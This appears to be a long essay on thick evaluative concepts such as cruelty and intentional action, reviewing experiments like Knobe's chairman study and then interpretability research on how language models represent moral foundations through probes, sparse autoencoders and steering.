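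The formula deals better with painful treatment, at least in simple cases. When a nurse scrubs a burn, the pain may lower the patient's welfare by 10 units, but preventing an infection may raise it by 50. Her action makes sense if she gives the patient's welfare a positive weight, and it isn't cruel. Suppose a father plunges his son into cold water whenever the boy stammers, sincerely believing that this will cure him. If we calculate the boy's welfare from the father's beliefs, the father also gives it a positive weight, yet many people would call the treatment cruel. If we use the actual effects instead, the father counts as cruel, but so does a doctor who prescribes a painful treatment on good evidence and turns out to be wrong. The difference is that the father should have known better, or paid more attention to his son's terror, and deciding what he should have noticed is itself an evaluation.

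The formula can distinguish ordinary boxers from cruel ones, although boxing at first seems to be a clear counterexample because each boxer is trying to hurt the other. If winning is worth 20 units to a boxer, he has a good reason to throw his punches even if his weight is zero. But suppose he could finish the fight in the second round and instead keeps his opponent standing so that he can go on hitting him. He gives up an easy win to cause more pain, which suggests a negative weight, and most people would call him cruel.

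A paid torturer is a harder case. He may torture only for the money and take no pleasure in the pain, so his gain and his weight could be the same as an ordinary boxer's. The most important difference is that the boxer's opponent agreed to fight. We could add a neutral condition, such as a signature on a contract. But a promoter might get a starving man to sign by refusing to feed him otherwise, and we would then have to decide whether he had agreed freely enough for his signature to count.

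### Whether the repairs remove the evaluation

Some of these repairs succeed without adding any evaluation. A curve replaced a straight line in the dictator game, the list of alternatives helped explain why people rejected some 8/2 offers more often than others, and the value of winning explained why an ordinary boxer isn't cruel. For fairness in the laboratory, successive formulas seem to be getting closer to what people do.

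For negligence and cruelty, the repairs don't seem to be converging in the same way. The mathematics stays simple, but choosing the inputs requires deciding which pleasures are legitimate, how much care someone owes a dog, and whether a starving man can freely agree to fight. We would expect this if the concepts were shapeless, although a few invented cases can't prove that they are.

A supporter of Replacement can reply that a forecaster doesn't have to answer these questions. The forecaster could survey people about which burdens count and how much one owes a dog, and enter the answers as numbers. Those numbers would be facts about what people think, and someone who cared about none of it could use them. This is a good reply about prediction, but it gives up the claim that a forecaster needn't track evaluations. It also doesn't help the depot's manager decide whether a cleaner's broken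 leg should count as much as a surgeon's, because the manager would still have to decide whether to follow the opinions in the survey.

Even a perfect formula might not be worth using. Dennett makes a similar point about the philosopher Paul Churchland, who expects neuroscience to replace talk of beliefs with something more accurate. People may be better off with a simpler description that is occasionally wrong than with a more accurate one that takes much more work. The drivers could see at once that Carol had been cruel, without estimating anybody's welfare. This is a good reason for people to keep the concept of cruelty, but a weaker reason for a machine that can handle much longer descriptions.

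## Whether predicting people requires tracking what they value

A forecaster who has to predict what people will call unfair or cruel needs to know something about their values. Experiments since 2003 suggest that people's answers to questions that seem factual also depend partly on what they think is good or bad. These include questions about whether someone did something on purpose, what caused a problem, and how much television it is normal to watch.

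### The chairman who didn't care

Philosophers used to disagree about whether people ever bring about side effects intentionally, meaning results they foresee but aren't aiming at. Alfred Mele held that they never do, while Michael Bratman thought that they sometimes do. In *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, Knobe (2003) put the question to 78 people in a Manhattan park.

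Some participants, chosen at random, read about a vice-president who tells the chairman of the board that a new programme will increase profits but will also harm the environment. The chairman answers, "I don't care at all about harming the environment," and says he just wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. The other participants read the same story, except that the programme helps the environment. Each participant then said whether the chairman in their story had harmed or helped the environment intentionally.

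Knobe also gave 42 people a story about a lieutenant who orders a squad to the top of a hill. The lieutenant knows this will move the soldiers into the enemy's line of fire (or, in the other version, out of it), but cares only about taking the hill.

| Side effect | Said it was intentional |
|---|---|
| The chairman harms the environment | 82% |
| The chairman helps the environment | 23% |
| The lieutenant moves soldiers into the line of fire | 77% |
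| The lieutenant moves soldiers out of the line of fire | 30% |

The chairman has the same aim, the same foresight and the same indifference in both versions. A forecaster who recorded only these states of mind would expect people to give the same answer both times. To predict the difference, the forecaster needs to know that most people think harming the environment is bad. Participants' ratings in the two experiments averaged 4.8 out of 6 for blame but 1.4 for praise, and those who gave more of either were more likely to say the side effect was intentional.

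The result has held up well. Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, tried to repeat 28 published findings, including this one. They recruited 15,305 people in 36 countries and territories and tested each finding on about half of their 125 samples. Only 15 of the 28 reappeared at the usual level of statistical significance. The chairman finding was one of them. FORRT's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, gives it a standardised effect size of 1.75, compared with 1.45 in the original. Across the 28 findings as a whole, *Many Labs 2* found little difference between Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies and others. That comparison wasn't specific to the chairman finding, but Uttich and Lombrozo (2010), in *Norms inform mental state ascriptions*, cite separate studies that found the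 effect across cultures and in preschool children.

### Choosing between two causes

People's judgements about causes show a similar influence. In *Normality and actual causal strength*, Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017) retell a story by Knobe and Ben Fraser. A receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. In practice, both groups take them. One day, an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen. Later, the receptionist needs to write down an important message, but there are no pens left.

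When a professor and an assistant in a story both take a pen, participants tend to say that the professor caused the problem. They are less inclined to say so when professors in the story are allowed to take pens. In another version, professors always took pens and assistants never did, and participants still tended to pick out the professor, so expecting professors to leave the pens alone doesn't explain the tendency.

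A forecaster could learn the rule about pens from the receptionist's emails. In a study about abortion and euthanasia, people with opposing moral views made opposing judgements about what someone's action had caused. Those judgements would be harder to predict, because no single list of rules would fit both groups. The forecaster would have to know which moral view each person held.

Icard and colleagues propose a formula for these judgements. They suppose that people who are wondering whether an event caused an outcome imagine alternatives, and that the more normal the event seems, the more often they imagine it happening. When they imagine that it didn't happen, they check whether the outcome would have failed to happen too, which measures how necessary the event was. When they imagine that it did, they check whether it would still have led to the outcome if other things had varied, which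 measures how sufficient it was. If *n* is the event's normality, from 0 to 1, its causal strength is

(1 − *n*) × necessity + *n* × sufficiency

Suppose Suzy and Billy enter a room at the same moment and set off a motion detector. If the detector needs two people, Billy's presence was necessary, so its necessity is 1. It was sufficient only if Suzy was there too, so its sufficiency equals the normality of her presence. If one person is enough, Billy's presence wasn't necessary but was sufficient by itself, so its necessity is 0 and its sufficiency is 1. Let the normality of Suzy's presence be 0.8, and the normality of Billy's be 0.8 if he is supposed to be there and 0.2 if he isn't.

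| Causal strength | Billy is allowed in | Billy is not allowed in |
|---|---|---|
| Billy, if the detector needs two people | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Suzy, if the detector needs two people | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| Billy, if one person is enough | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Suzy, if one person is enough | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Earlier experiments had found that when the detector needs two people, Billy seems more of a cause if he breaks a rule, and Suzy seems less of one. Nobody had predicted that breaking a rule would make Billy seem less of a cause when one person is enough. Icard and colleagues tested this with four stories and analysed answers from 426 people, who rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that Billy had caused the outcome. When both people were needed, the average rating was 5.61 if he broke a rule and 3.37 if he didn't. When one was enough, it was 3.25 if he broke a rule and 4.18 if he didn't. A second experiment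 found the same pattern for events that were unusual but broke no rule.

This is the kind of formula that supporters of Replacement want. It is short, and it made a surprising prediction that turned out to be right. But someone still has to supply the value of *n*, which in Billy's case requires knowing what people think he was supposed to do.

Causal claims can also inform listeners about norms. Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg argue in *Learning from explanations* that an explanation can indicate how normal the cited cause is. If someone says that the office ran out of pens because Professor Smith took one, a listener may guess that professors weren't supposed to take them. A listener who never thought about norms would miss that inference.

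### Between the average and the ideal

The formula uses a single number for normality, whether an event is rare or forbidden. Bear and Knobe provide evidence in *Normality* that people combine what is common with what is good when they judge what is normal. They asked 92 people about 20 quantities. Each person estimated either the average amount, the ideal amount or a normal amount.

| | Average | Ideal | Normal |
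|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of television a day | 4.00 | 2.34 | 3.03 |
| Hours of exercise a week | 5.37 | 7.31 | 6.77 |
| Lies told a week | 24.25 | 2.75 | 8.43 |
| Minutes a doctor is late | 17.78 | 3.97 | 18.47 |
| Books read a year | 10.07 | 26.15 | 9.90 |

The normal amount fell between the average and the ideal for 14 of the 20 quantities, much as reasonable amounts did in the study of reasonableness described earlier. Doctors' lateness and books were among the exceptions. A forecaster who knew only the averages would do well overall, because the averages accounted for 93 per cent of the variation in normal amounts (on a logarithmic scale), and adding the ideals raised this only to 96 per cent. The fit was this close partly because the quantities ranged from a few computer crashes a month to two thousand calories a day, so almost any sensible guess would get the rough scale right. But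 the forecaster's guess at the normal amount for lies would be nearly three times too high.

A further experiment tested whether ideals affect what people think is normal. Bear and Knobe invented a hunting tool called a "stagnar" and showed participants 100 of them for one second each. Each stagnar had a grade from A to F for how good it was for hunting, and the length that earned the best grades varied randomly between participants. Some participants then adjusted a picture to show a normal stagnar, and both the average length and the best length influenced their answers. Others adjusted the picture to show an average stagnar. The best length did not influence their answers in the same way, so the grades hadn't simply confused people about the average.

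Ideals affect how people use the word "many" as well as "normal". Bear and Knobe cite a study that described a fire in which half the children died and half survived. Participants were more willing to agree that many children had died than that many had survived. A forecaster who thought that "many" depended only on numbers would have expected no difference.

### Artists who only want the money

Values can also affect whether people think a noun applies. Greg makes paintings that hang in galleries and museums, but he doesn't care about their beauty or originality. He copies the latest fashions to make as much money as possible. In one sense he is obviously an artist, but people may also feel that he isn't truly one.

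In 2013, Knobe, Sandeep Prasada and George Newman proposed that "artist", "scientist" and similar nouns express "dual character concepts", which have two standards for membership. For "artist", Guo, Dweck and Markman (2021), in *Gender Categories as Dual-Character Concepts?*, describe the first standard as artistic skills and the second as aesthetic sensibility and values. Del Pinal and Reuter, in *Jack is a True Scientist*, suggest that the second standard is a commitment to an idealised version of the role. Unlike "cruel", these nouns can be used without evaluating anyone, as when someone is listed as an artist on a tax form.

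Someone who knew only the descriptive standard for being a man would misunderstand some ordinary remarks. Leslie (2015) takes the title *Hillary Clinton is the Only Man in the Obama Administration* from a remark by an acquaintance. He was mainly insulting the men in the administration by implying that they were weak and ineffectual, and he wasn't mistaken about who was male.

Phillips and Plunkett (2023), in *Are there really any dual-character concepts?*, doubt that dual-character nouns are special. They wrote new stories for nouns that supposedly have only one standard, such as "table of contents". In one, Laura translates a book badly and produces a table of contents with mistranslated titles, wrong page numbers and essays that don't exist. Across these stories, participants tended to agree both that the noun applied in a sense and that it didn't truly apply, with average ratings of 55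 and 62 out of 100.

Phillips and Plunkett also put the original descriptions into different conversations. In one, artists gossiping at a café wonder whether Greg counts as an artist. In another, tax attorneys need to know whether he counts as one so they can assign him to the right specialist. Across ten nouns like "artist", people who read conversations like the café one gave average ratings of 54 to statements like "Greg is an artist" and 49 to their denials. For conversations like the attorneys', the averages were 59 and 42.

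If Phillips and Plunkett are right, predicting what people will say about Greg requires knowing what matters to them in that conversation, not just memorising a list of nouns with two standards. But tax attorneys care about which rules apply to his income, so this needn't involve thinking well or badly of him.

### Three explanations

These results could mean that understanding people is partly evaluative, but that depends on why they occur. Uttich and Lombrozo distinguish three explanations of the chairman experiment.

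Knobe has argued that using the concept of intentional action competently involves moral considerations. People use the concept to decide who deserves praise or blame as well as to predict and explain behaviour, so those who say the chairman harmed the environment intentionally are not mistaken.

Another explanation is that people have a neutral concept of intention but apply it wrongly because they want to blame the chairman. The psychologist Mark Alicke has developed this kind of account for judgements about causes. There is independent evidence that blame depends on more than what someone knew and intended. Kupfer and colleagues (2026) report in *Mental states* that Alicke and others found people blame an identical reckless act more harshly when it does more damage. They also describe a study in which people took worse damage as a sign that the person had been more careless.

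The motion detector is a problem for this explanation. If people exaggerated Billy's role because they blamed him, breaking a rule should never make him seem less of a cause, but it does when one person is enough to set off the detector. Icard and colleagues don't rule out blame entirely. When Billy's wrongdoing helped to bring about something good, it raised people's ratings of him as a cause by less than in the other stories, perhaps because they were reluctant to give him credit. Their evidence is about judgements of causes, so blame could still distort judgements about intentions.

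Uttich and Lombrozo prefer a third explanation, that breaking a norm reveals more about a person's mind than following one. Someone who wears a gown at a graduation ceremony may not like gowns, because everybody there is supposed to wear one, but someone who wears one to a café must have a reason of their own. A chairman who harms the environment shows that he values profit more than the environment, while a chairman who happens to help it could have almost any priorities. Proft, Dieball and Rakoczy (2019) describe a related account by Richard Holton, who thinks that knowingly breaking a norm is enough to break it intentionally, whereas following one intentionally requires caring about it.

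To test their explanation, Uttich and Lombrozo changed the norm but kept the side effect the same. In one story, the chairman's programme had a 25 per cent chance of harming the environment, and did so. In one version, the industry standard allowed such programmes only if the chance was under 5 per cent, and in the other, only if it was under 45 per cent. Across this and similar stories, people were more willing to call a side effect intentional when the action broke the standard. They were also more willing to do so when the action broke a convention about the colour of a product, which has no obvious moral importance.

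They also asked students to imagine working for a supervillain whose henchmen are supposed to do as much evil as possible. A henchman called Bob robs a bank, knowing that his method will also make the townspeople ill (or, in another version, healthier). He doesn't care either way. The usual difference disappeared, and the students were, if anything, slightly more inclined to say Bob had intentionally helped the town than that he had intentionally harmed it. When they answered from their own point of view, they still thought harming the town was bad.

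These results favour the third explanation, but some of them are weak. The supervillain experiment had only eight students in each condition. Changing the industry standard had a modest effect, raising the average rating of whether the chairman had acted intentionally from 4.42 to 4.96 out of 7 in a larger follow-up with 431 people. Replacing "help" with "harm" in Knobe's original story raised it from 1.4 to 5.3 in another group. Uttich and Lombrozo reply that the action and its outcome were the same in both versions of the industry story, so any difference in ratings suggests that norms matter. They think the ratings were fairly high in both versions because people also applied their own norm against harming the environment. In *Testing the rational scientist model of the side-effect effect*, Papadopoulos used psychiatric labels to change which norms people applied to a character, and the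 first results went against the explanation's predictions.

But the third explanation accounts for one case better than the others do. A city planner reluctantly approves a plan that will reduce pollution but put people out of work, and says that he feels awful about it. Most people think the unemployment is bad but don't say that he caused it intentionally. If badness alone made people call a side effect intentional, they would say he did. According to the third explanation, people learn what he values from his remark, so they don't have to infer it. None of the explanations accounts for everything, and several processes may be involved.

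### What a reasoner without evaluation would get wrong

If Knobe is right, a reasoner that had no evaluative concepts and didn't represent other people's evaluations would lack part of the ordinary concept of intentional action. It could know that the chairman foresaw the harm and didn't care, but not why people call the harm intentional and not the help. Knobe's view would also make non-evaluative descriptions harder to write. The plain account of the depot relied on what Carol expected and wanted, and a strict writer would have to be careful about adding that she humiliated Owen "intentionally". The writer could still manage without the word, since Knobe himself describes the chairman's state of mind in full without using it.

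If blame distorts a neutral concept, the same reasoner might understand the chairman better than most people do, because it wouldn't attribute to him an intention he didn't have. But it would be bad at predicting what a jury, a newspaper or the chairman's neighbours would say about him, because that requires knowing what they blamed him for.

If Uttich and Lombrozo are right, the reasoner would also be worse at predicting what the chairman himself would do. In their third experiment, 156 students predicted how the chairman and a doctor would behave the following month. Those who had read about a harmful side effect expected worse behaviour than those who had read about a helpful one, clearly for the chairman and less clearly for the doctor. This shows that people treat a broken norm as evidence about future conduct. The chairman was fictional, so the experiment couldn't test whether their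 predictions were accurate, but it is plausible that broken norms are such evidence. We would learn little about Carol from her handing Owen the page if the company required every manager to have new rules read aloud by a driver picked at random. We learn much more because she had promised to keep his secret.

The reasoner might try to use rarity instead. Because most people keep most promises, it could treat Carol's behaviour as unusual and learn something about her from that. Uttich and Lombrozo suspect that unusual behaviour is informative in a similar way. Rarity would often work as a substitute because people generally follow the norms they accept, but it would fail where they don't, as in the office where professors always took pens. Taking one was usual there, and people still picked out the professor as the cause.

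A reasoner could also learn a shortcut, such as predicting "intentional" whenever a story contains the word "harm". That would work for the chairman but not for Bob or the supervillain. To predict how the students would judge Bob, the reasoner has to know which norms they are applying to him. Besides knowing the rules, it has to represent some people as caring whether others follow them, because a rule that everybody regards as defunct gives nobody a reason to obey it. Representing people as caring about this is a way of tracking an evaluation.

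### Why tracking may be enough

The experiments therefore give good reason to think that predicting people's judgements requires tracking their evaluations, even when the judgements seem factual. They don't suggest that the predictor must share those evaluations. Someone who knew how two groups felt about euthanasia might predict the causal judgements of both, although nobody could agree with both. The students working for the supervillain answered by his norms without adopting them. But the students had ordinary values they could reverse, so their success doesn't show that a reasoner with no values could do the same.

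The results also don't show that a forecaster needs thick concepts in addition to thin ones. Letter grades, which are about as thin as evaluations can be, were enough to change what people thought was a normal stagnar. Icard and colleagues' formula needs only one number for how normal an event is. Knowing that people think harming the environment is bad is enough to predict most answers about the chairman.

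But the experimenters had already supplied much of the evaluative information a forecaster would need. They told participants that the programme would harm the environment, that professors weren't supposed to take pens and which stagnars were best. Nobody told the drivers at the depot that Carol had broken a norm. To predict whether they would say that she had humiliated Owen on purpose, a forecaster would first have to work out that they would object to what she did, even though asking a driver to read the new rules aloud was an ordinary request. Thin concepts might be enough for that too, if the forecaster knew in sufficient detail what the drivers thought good and bad. None of these experiments compared a forecaster who had only thin concepts with one who could also think of Carol's conduct as cruel or as a betrayal.

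## How language models apply and represent thick concepts

Developers train a language model to predict the next piece of a text, using an enormous quantity of human writing. Most then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. The model has not grown up in a village where people object to lewdness, so if it can sort new acts as the villagers do, it might seem to be the successful outsider that McDowell thought impossible. Researchers can also examine a model's inner workings much more closely than an anthropologist's, and see how it organizes what it has learned.

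### Tests of moral judgement

Some early projects came close to testing how language models use thick concepts. Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021, was trained on a large collection of people's judgements and answered questions about everyday conduct with verdicts such as "it's rude". The ETHICS benchmark, from about the same time, included a task in which models matched short scenes with character traits.

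Small models can now handle much of this material. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) tested 14 openly available models, all far weaker than the best models of 2026, on 400 one-sentence scenarios from ETHICS. Half the scenarios describe acceptable conduct, such as training an enormous dog to shake hands, and the rest describe unacceptable conduct, such as smothering a crying baby. Given one scenario of each kind, a typical model scored the acceptable one higher about nine times in ten. The lowest figure for any model was 73 per cent.

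They also wrote pairs of phrases that differ by a word or so, such as "comforting a crying child at the playground" and "mocking a crying child at the playground". Each pair concerned morality, prudence, manners, taste or the quality of someone's evidence, and five people checked which of these standards applied. When the prompt was only the phrase followed by "is", the models' predicted next words were more favourable for the better version in at least 94 per cent of pairs. When the models had to complete "is a matter of" after five examples, they gave the highest probability to the standard the people had chosen in 81 to 92 per cent of cases, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

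These results show that models can apply thin concepts and tell broad kinds of evaluation apart, but not that they can apply thick ones such as "cruel" or "negligent". A model could classify mocking a child as bad, and as a moral matter, without distinguishing cruelty from unfairness. To call a driver negligent, it would have to judge how much care the driver owed, which none of these phrases tests.

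*Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) describes a task in which models arranged 15 ethical concepts along three dimensions. Several models separated positive concepts from negative ones. Others separated concepts about a person's character from those about justice in society, or what is permissible from what is obligatory. The task shows how models describe such concepts, which may differ from how they apply them.

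The same models ranked five areas of moral concern, and their rankings resembled those of political liberals, who tend to put harm and fairness first. The models typically justified this by describing loyalty, authority and purity as more dependent on particular groups and traditions. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that training mainly on English text can skew models towards the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, and that the skew may persist when people use other languages. A model with this skew might apply "disrespectful" much as an American would, and so misjudge what people in a village elsewhere would call disrespectful.

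### The chairman's story again

The story of the chairman who harms or helps the environment also tests whether a model takes account of what people think is bad. GPT-3.5, an old model, did poorly when *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023) put the questions to it hundreds of times. Every run gave the harmful chairman the highest level of blame, and 99.2 per cent gave the helpful chairman the highest level of praise. Knobe's participants, by contrast, gave plenty of blame but hardly any praise, and they disagreed with one another.

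Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, used 80 stories of this kind, half with a bad side effect and half with a good one. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing but not caring that it will kill babies. They tested base models, which have only learned to predict text, and fine-tuned versions of the same models, which were trained further to follow instructions. They collected 283 ratings of each story from each model, on a scale from 0 (not intentional) to 10 (fully intentional).

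| | Bad side effect | Good side effect | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 5.59 | 5.35 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 3.61 | 3.55 | 0.06 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Gemma 2 27B, base | 4.83 | 4.44 | 0.39 |
| Gemma 2 27B, fine-tuned | 9.83 | 3.76 | 6.07 |
| People | 7.62 | 4.47 | 3.15 |

Every fine-tuned model distinguished the two kinds of story, but the base models barely did. The largest fine-tuned model showed a bigger difference than people did, although the human figures come from only 22 people who read a quarter of the stories.

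The base models' poor results are surprising, because the writing they learned from presumably contains the asymmetry. Raimondi and colleagues suggest that predicting text doesn't require a model to judge consistently, and that fine-tuning brings out a tendency that was already there. A more mundane explanation is that base models are poor at answering questions on a numerical scale, which would fit their averages near the middle of the scale.

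Raimondi and colleagues call the asymmetry a bias and try to remove it. When they copied the base model's internal activity into the fine-tuned model at a single layer, the difference almost vanished. They conclude that the bias is located in particular layers. But the activity at one layer depends on all the earlier ones, so the copying also discarded whatever fine-tuning had changed in those layers. Removing the asymmetry may also not improve the model, because the corrected model will be worse at predicting what people say, whether or not Knobe is right about the concept of intentional action.

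### Why values may be harder to model than facts

*Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (Queloz 2025) gives a reason to expect language models to have more trouble with values than with other subjects. Queloz thinks much of the optimism about these models assumes that truth is systematic, meaning that true statements don't contradict one another and many of them support others. If some of a model's training text gives the wrong year for a battle, the dates of the siege before it and the treaty after it may expose the mistake. Such connections may also let the model work out a date that no text mentions.

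In Queloz's view, normative domains are not systematic in this way, because there are many values, they can conflict, and no common scale measures them all. Suppose the owner of the depot asks a driver who knows Owen's secret whether Owen can be trusted with the hazard labels. Honesty is a reason to answer, but loyalty is a reason to say nothing. The driver could know everything that honesty requires without learning what loyalty requires, or which matters more here. If half the writers in a model's training text would tell the owner and half wouldn't, neither half is necessarily making a mistake that more text would correct. Queloz concludes that AI will struggle to model such domains comprehensively, and that people remain indispensable in deciding what to do.

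This worry differs from shapelessness, which concerns the cases under a single concept. Even if "loyal" had a neutral definition, loyalty could still conflict with honesty. The worry is also more serious for practical competence than for prediction. Whether this driver will tell the owner is a fact about her, and facts about people's opinions may be systematic even if values aren't. For example, someone who has kept three secrets will probably keep a fourth. But a model might still go wrong when predicting people's answers if it treats a real disagreement as an error and gives one answer where people give two, as GPT-3.5 did with the chairman.

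### How researchers look inside a model

A language model represents each word or part of a word in a text as a long list of numbers, which it recalculates in each of its layers. These lists are the model's internal activity. In a small model, each list might contain 2,048 numbers, which fix a point in a space with 2,048 dimensions, just as two numbers can fix a point on a map.

A direction is a line in this space along which some feature varies. To look for a cruelty direction, a researcher could give the model many descriptions of cruel acts and many of harmless ones, average the lists for each group, and subtract the harmless average from the cruel one. Suppose each list has only two numbers, and the averages are (5, 2) for the cruel acts and (2, −2) for the harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), or (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to a length of 1. A new text with the activity (4, 1) then scores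 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 3.2. Another with the activity (1, −1) scores −0.2, so the first text lies much further in the cruel direction.

A probe is a simple classifier that gives each number in the list a weight and adjusts the weights until the weighted sum separates the two groups as well as possible. The final weights define a direction.

Researchers compare two directions by their cosine, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two directions picked at random almost always have a cosine close to 0.

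A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that learns, without labelled groups, to rebuild each list approximately by adding together a few directions, called features, from a very large stock. Yu and colleagues used one with about 131,000 features that allowed 64 at a time. Researchers can look up the texts that activate a feature most strongly and try to work out what those texts have in common.

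Steering changes the activity instead of only reading it. Adding twice the direction (0.6, 0.8) to the activity (1, −1) gives (2.2, 0.6), and the model continues computing with the new values. If it then describes a harmless act as cruel, this shows that activity along that direction can affect what it writes. It doesn't prove that the model normally relies on that direction, because the researcher added the extra activity.

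### Five moral foundations in 14 models

Yu and colleagues used Moral Foundations Theory, which holds that moral judgement draws on several distinct concerns. They studied care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity in seven base models and their seven fine-tuned versions. The models had between 7 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

They began with a published set of short stories about breaches of each foundation and of ordinary social norms. They used another language model to help expand the set to about 200 stories per category, and people then checked the stories. For each foundation, they averaged the activity at the end of its stories and subtracted the average for the social-norm stories. They then tested the resulting directions on a separate set of Reddit posts that people had already labelled by foundation.

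In all seven base models, the posts about each of the five foundations scored higher than comparison posts. The models had therefore learned these distinctions from predicting text, before any training in how to behave. Fine-tuning then changed them. For example, it sharpened the distinction for care in one Llama model and blurred the distinctions for all five foundations in one Qwen model.

The separation was modest. In the typical base model, a post about authority outscored a comparison post about 61 per cent of the time, and a post about loyalty did so about 56 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. These figures somewhat overstate the separation, because Yu and colleagues used the layer where each foundation stood out most. In a third of the layers of the smaller Llama base model, comparison posts tended to score higher than posts about the foundation.

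Steering had a clearer effect. Yu and colleagues pushed each model's activity along each direction, by up to a fifth of the activity's usual size, and recorded the model's answers to a moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the answers shifted roughly in proportion to the push. For example, agreement with the items about care rose when they pushed towards care and fell when they pushed away from it. In the 11 models where they checked, scores on a test of general knowledge fell by at most 2.25 percentage points, so general damage to the models does not explain the shifts. Here too, they tried every layer and chose the one that worked best.

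The effects partly carried over to other questions. Pushing the models from authority towards care moved their answers on a separate questionnaire about personal values in the expected direction 76 per cent of the time, but only 4 of the 14 models changed how they described their own politics in the expected direction.

Yu and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find narrower features close to some of the directions. In one Llama model, the features close to the care direction included separate ones for physical suffering and emotional distress, which are more similar in breadth to thick concepts than "care" is. Steering with ten of the narrower features together usually had at least as strong an effect as steering with the original direction.

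### Six directions with something in common

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examines how such directions relate to one another. If they all pointed the same way, the model would be detecting that something is moral without distinguishing care from fairness. If they were all at right angles, it would be representing the moral foundations as unrelated. Directions that differ but are partly aligned would suggest that the model distinguishes the foundations and also represents something they share.

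The study used three small base models from one developer and added a sixth foundation, liberty. For each foundation, it paired 40 moral sentences with neutral ones of similar length and topic. It trained a probe on 32 of these pairs to find the foundation's direction, then tested the probe on the other eight. The probes were nearly always right, but with only 16 test sentences per foundation, even a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy of about 79 per cent.

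In the main model, the average cosine between the six directions was 0.26, or an angle of about 75 degrees. The directions were far from identical, but much more aligned than unrelated directions would be. Reblitz-Richardson also trained six probes in the same way for sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. Their average cosine was 0.013, or nearly a right angle, so the common component was not something that any six probes would have produced.

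Its size depends on the method, however. When Reblitz-Richardson compared six non-moral concepts with one shared set of neutral sentences, instead of pairing each sentence with its own neutral one, the average cosine between the concepts rose to 0.53. The control also does not identify what the common component is. Moral sentences tend to be emotionally charged, and Reblitz-Richardson did not test whether six kinds of emotional but non-moral sentences would share as much.

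Reblitz-Richardson also looked at dilemmas that set two foundations against each other, such as care against authority when a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller. The direction for each kind of dilemma overlapped more with the directions for its two foundations than with those for other pairs. But the two foundations accounted for at most about 12 per cent of the dilemma's direction. Much of the rest may be due to the dilemmas being brief stories, while the other sentences were plain statements.

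### Where the two studies disagree

Both studies found that the foundations are distinct, but that models don't group them as the theory predicts, with care and fairness in one group and loyalty, authority and sanctity in another. Reblitz-Richardson's result is only an absence of evidence for that grouping. Six foundations can be divided into two groups of three in just ten ways, so even a perfect match with the theory would have occurred by chance one time in ten.

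The two studies found different arrangements of the moral foundations. Yu and colleagues found that sanctity stood apart from the other four foundations in 12 of their 14 models. In Reblitz-Richardson's models, the most consistent pattern was that sanctity grouped with care, perhaps because both involve protecting something vulnerable. Yu and colleagues say their results support the view that morality has several irreducible dimensions, while Reblitz-Richardson puts more weight on what the dimensions share.

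The studies may disagree partly because they subtracted different things. Yu and colleagues compared breaches of a foundation with breaches of ordinary social norms. If both involve disapproval, the subtraction would tend to remove it. Reblitz-Richardson compared moral sentences with neutral ones, which would leave the disapproval in. The studies also used different models and measures of closeness. Until someone runs both methods on the same models, it would be rash to conclude that language models organise morality in either way.

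### One kind of good or several

Liga and colleagues' experiments suggest that some of what moral judgements share inside a model isn't specifically moral. In each model, they picked out the ten attention heads (the parts that bring in information from earlier words) that seemed most specific to moral answers. These heads contributed just as much to judgements about manners, prudence, taste and evidence. They also built a direction from the worse to the better versions in pairs unrelated to morality. Steering along it made all 14 models more favourable about moral conduct, and also about things like a harvest.

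So these models seem to have a general representation of good and bad, along with separate information about which standard applies. *Value Entanglement* (2026) reports that some models conflate different kinds of good. Its test sentences vary in both morality and grammar. For example, a model may have to rate the morality of "I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes."

This arrangement resembles Elstein and Hurka's account, in which a thick concept combines a thin evaluation with something more specific, so it gives Separability some support. But identifying the standard as etiquette does not describe, in non-evaluative terms, what makes a remark rude. We may also learn little about the structure of the concept "rude" from how a small network stores information, just as we learn little about the meanings of words from the layout of a dictionary.

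Liga and colleagues also found features in sparse autoencoders that seemed to respond to moral content, but most responded mainly to the word "morally" at the end of the prompt. A phrase about a harvest that ended in "is morally" activated these features at least 70 per cent as strongly as a moral phrase did. A researcher who found a "cruelty" feature would therefore have to check that it responds to what Carol did and not just to the word "cruel".

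Even a genuine feature may not affect what a model does. A simple classifier using the output of the ten heads could identify which of the five standards applied with 83 per cent accuracy. But it did equally well with ten heads chosen at random, and the original ten played much the same role whichever standard applied. Information about the standard was available almost everywhere, including places where it seemed to make no difference.

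### What a model's success would show about the outsider

If a language model applied "lewd" to new acts as accurately as members of the community that uses the word, it might have done so by learning the word's evaluative point, as McDowell said anyone would have to. Unlike McDowell's outsider, the model was trained on people's sermons, quarrels and explanations of what they object to.

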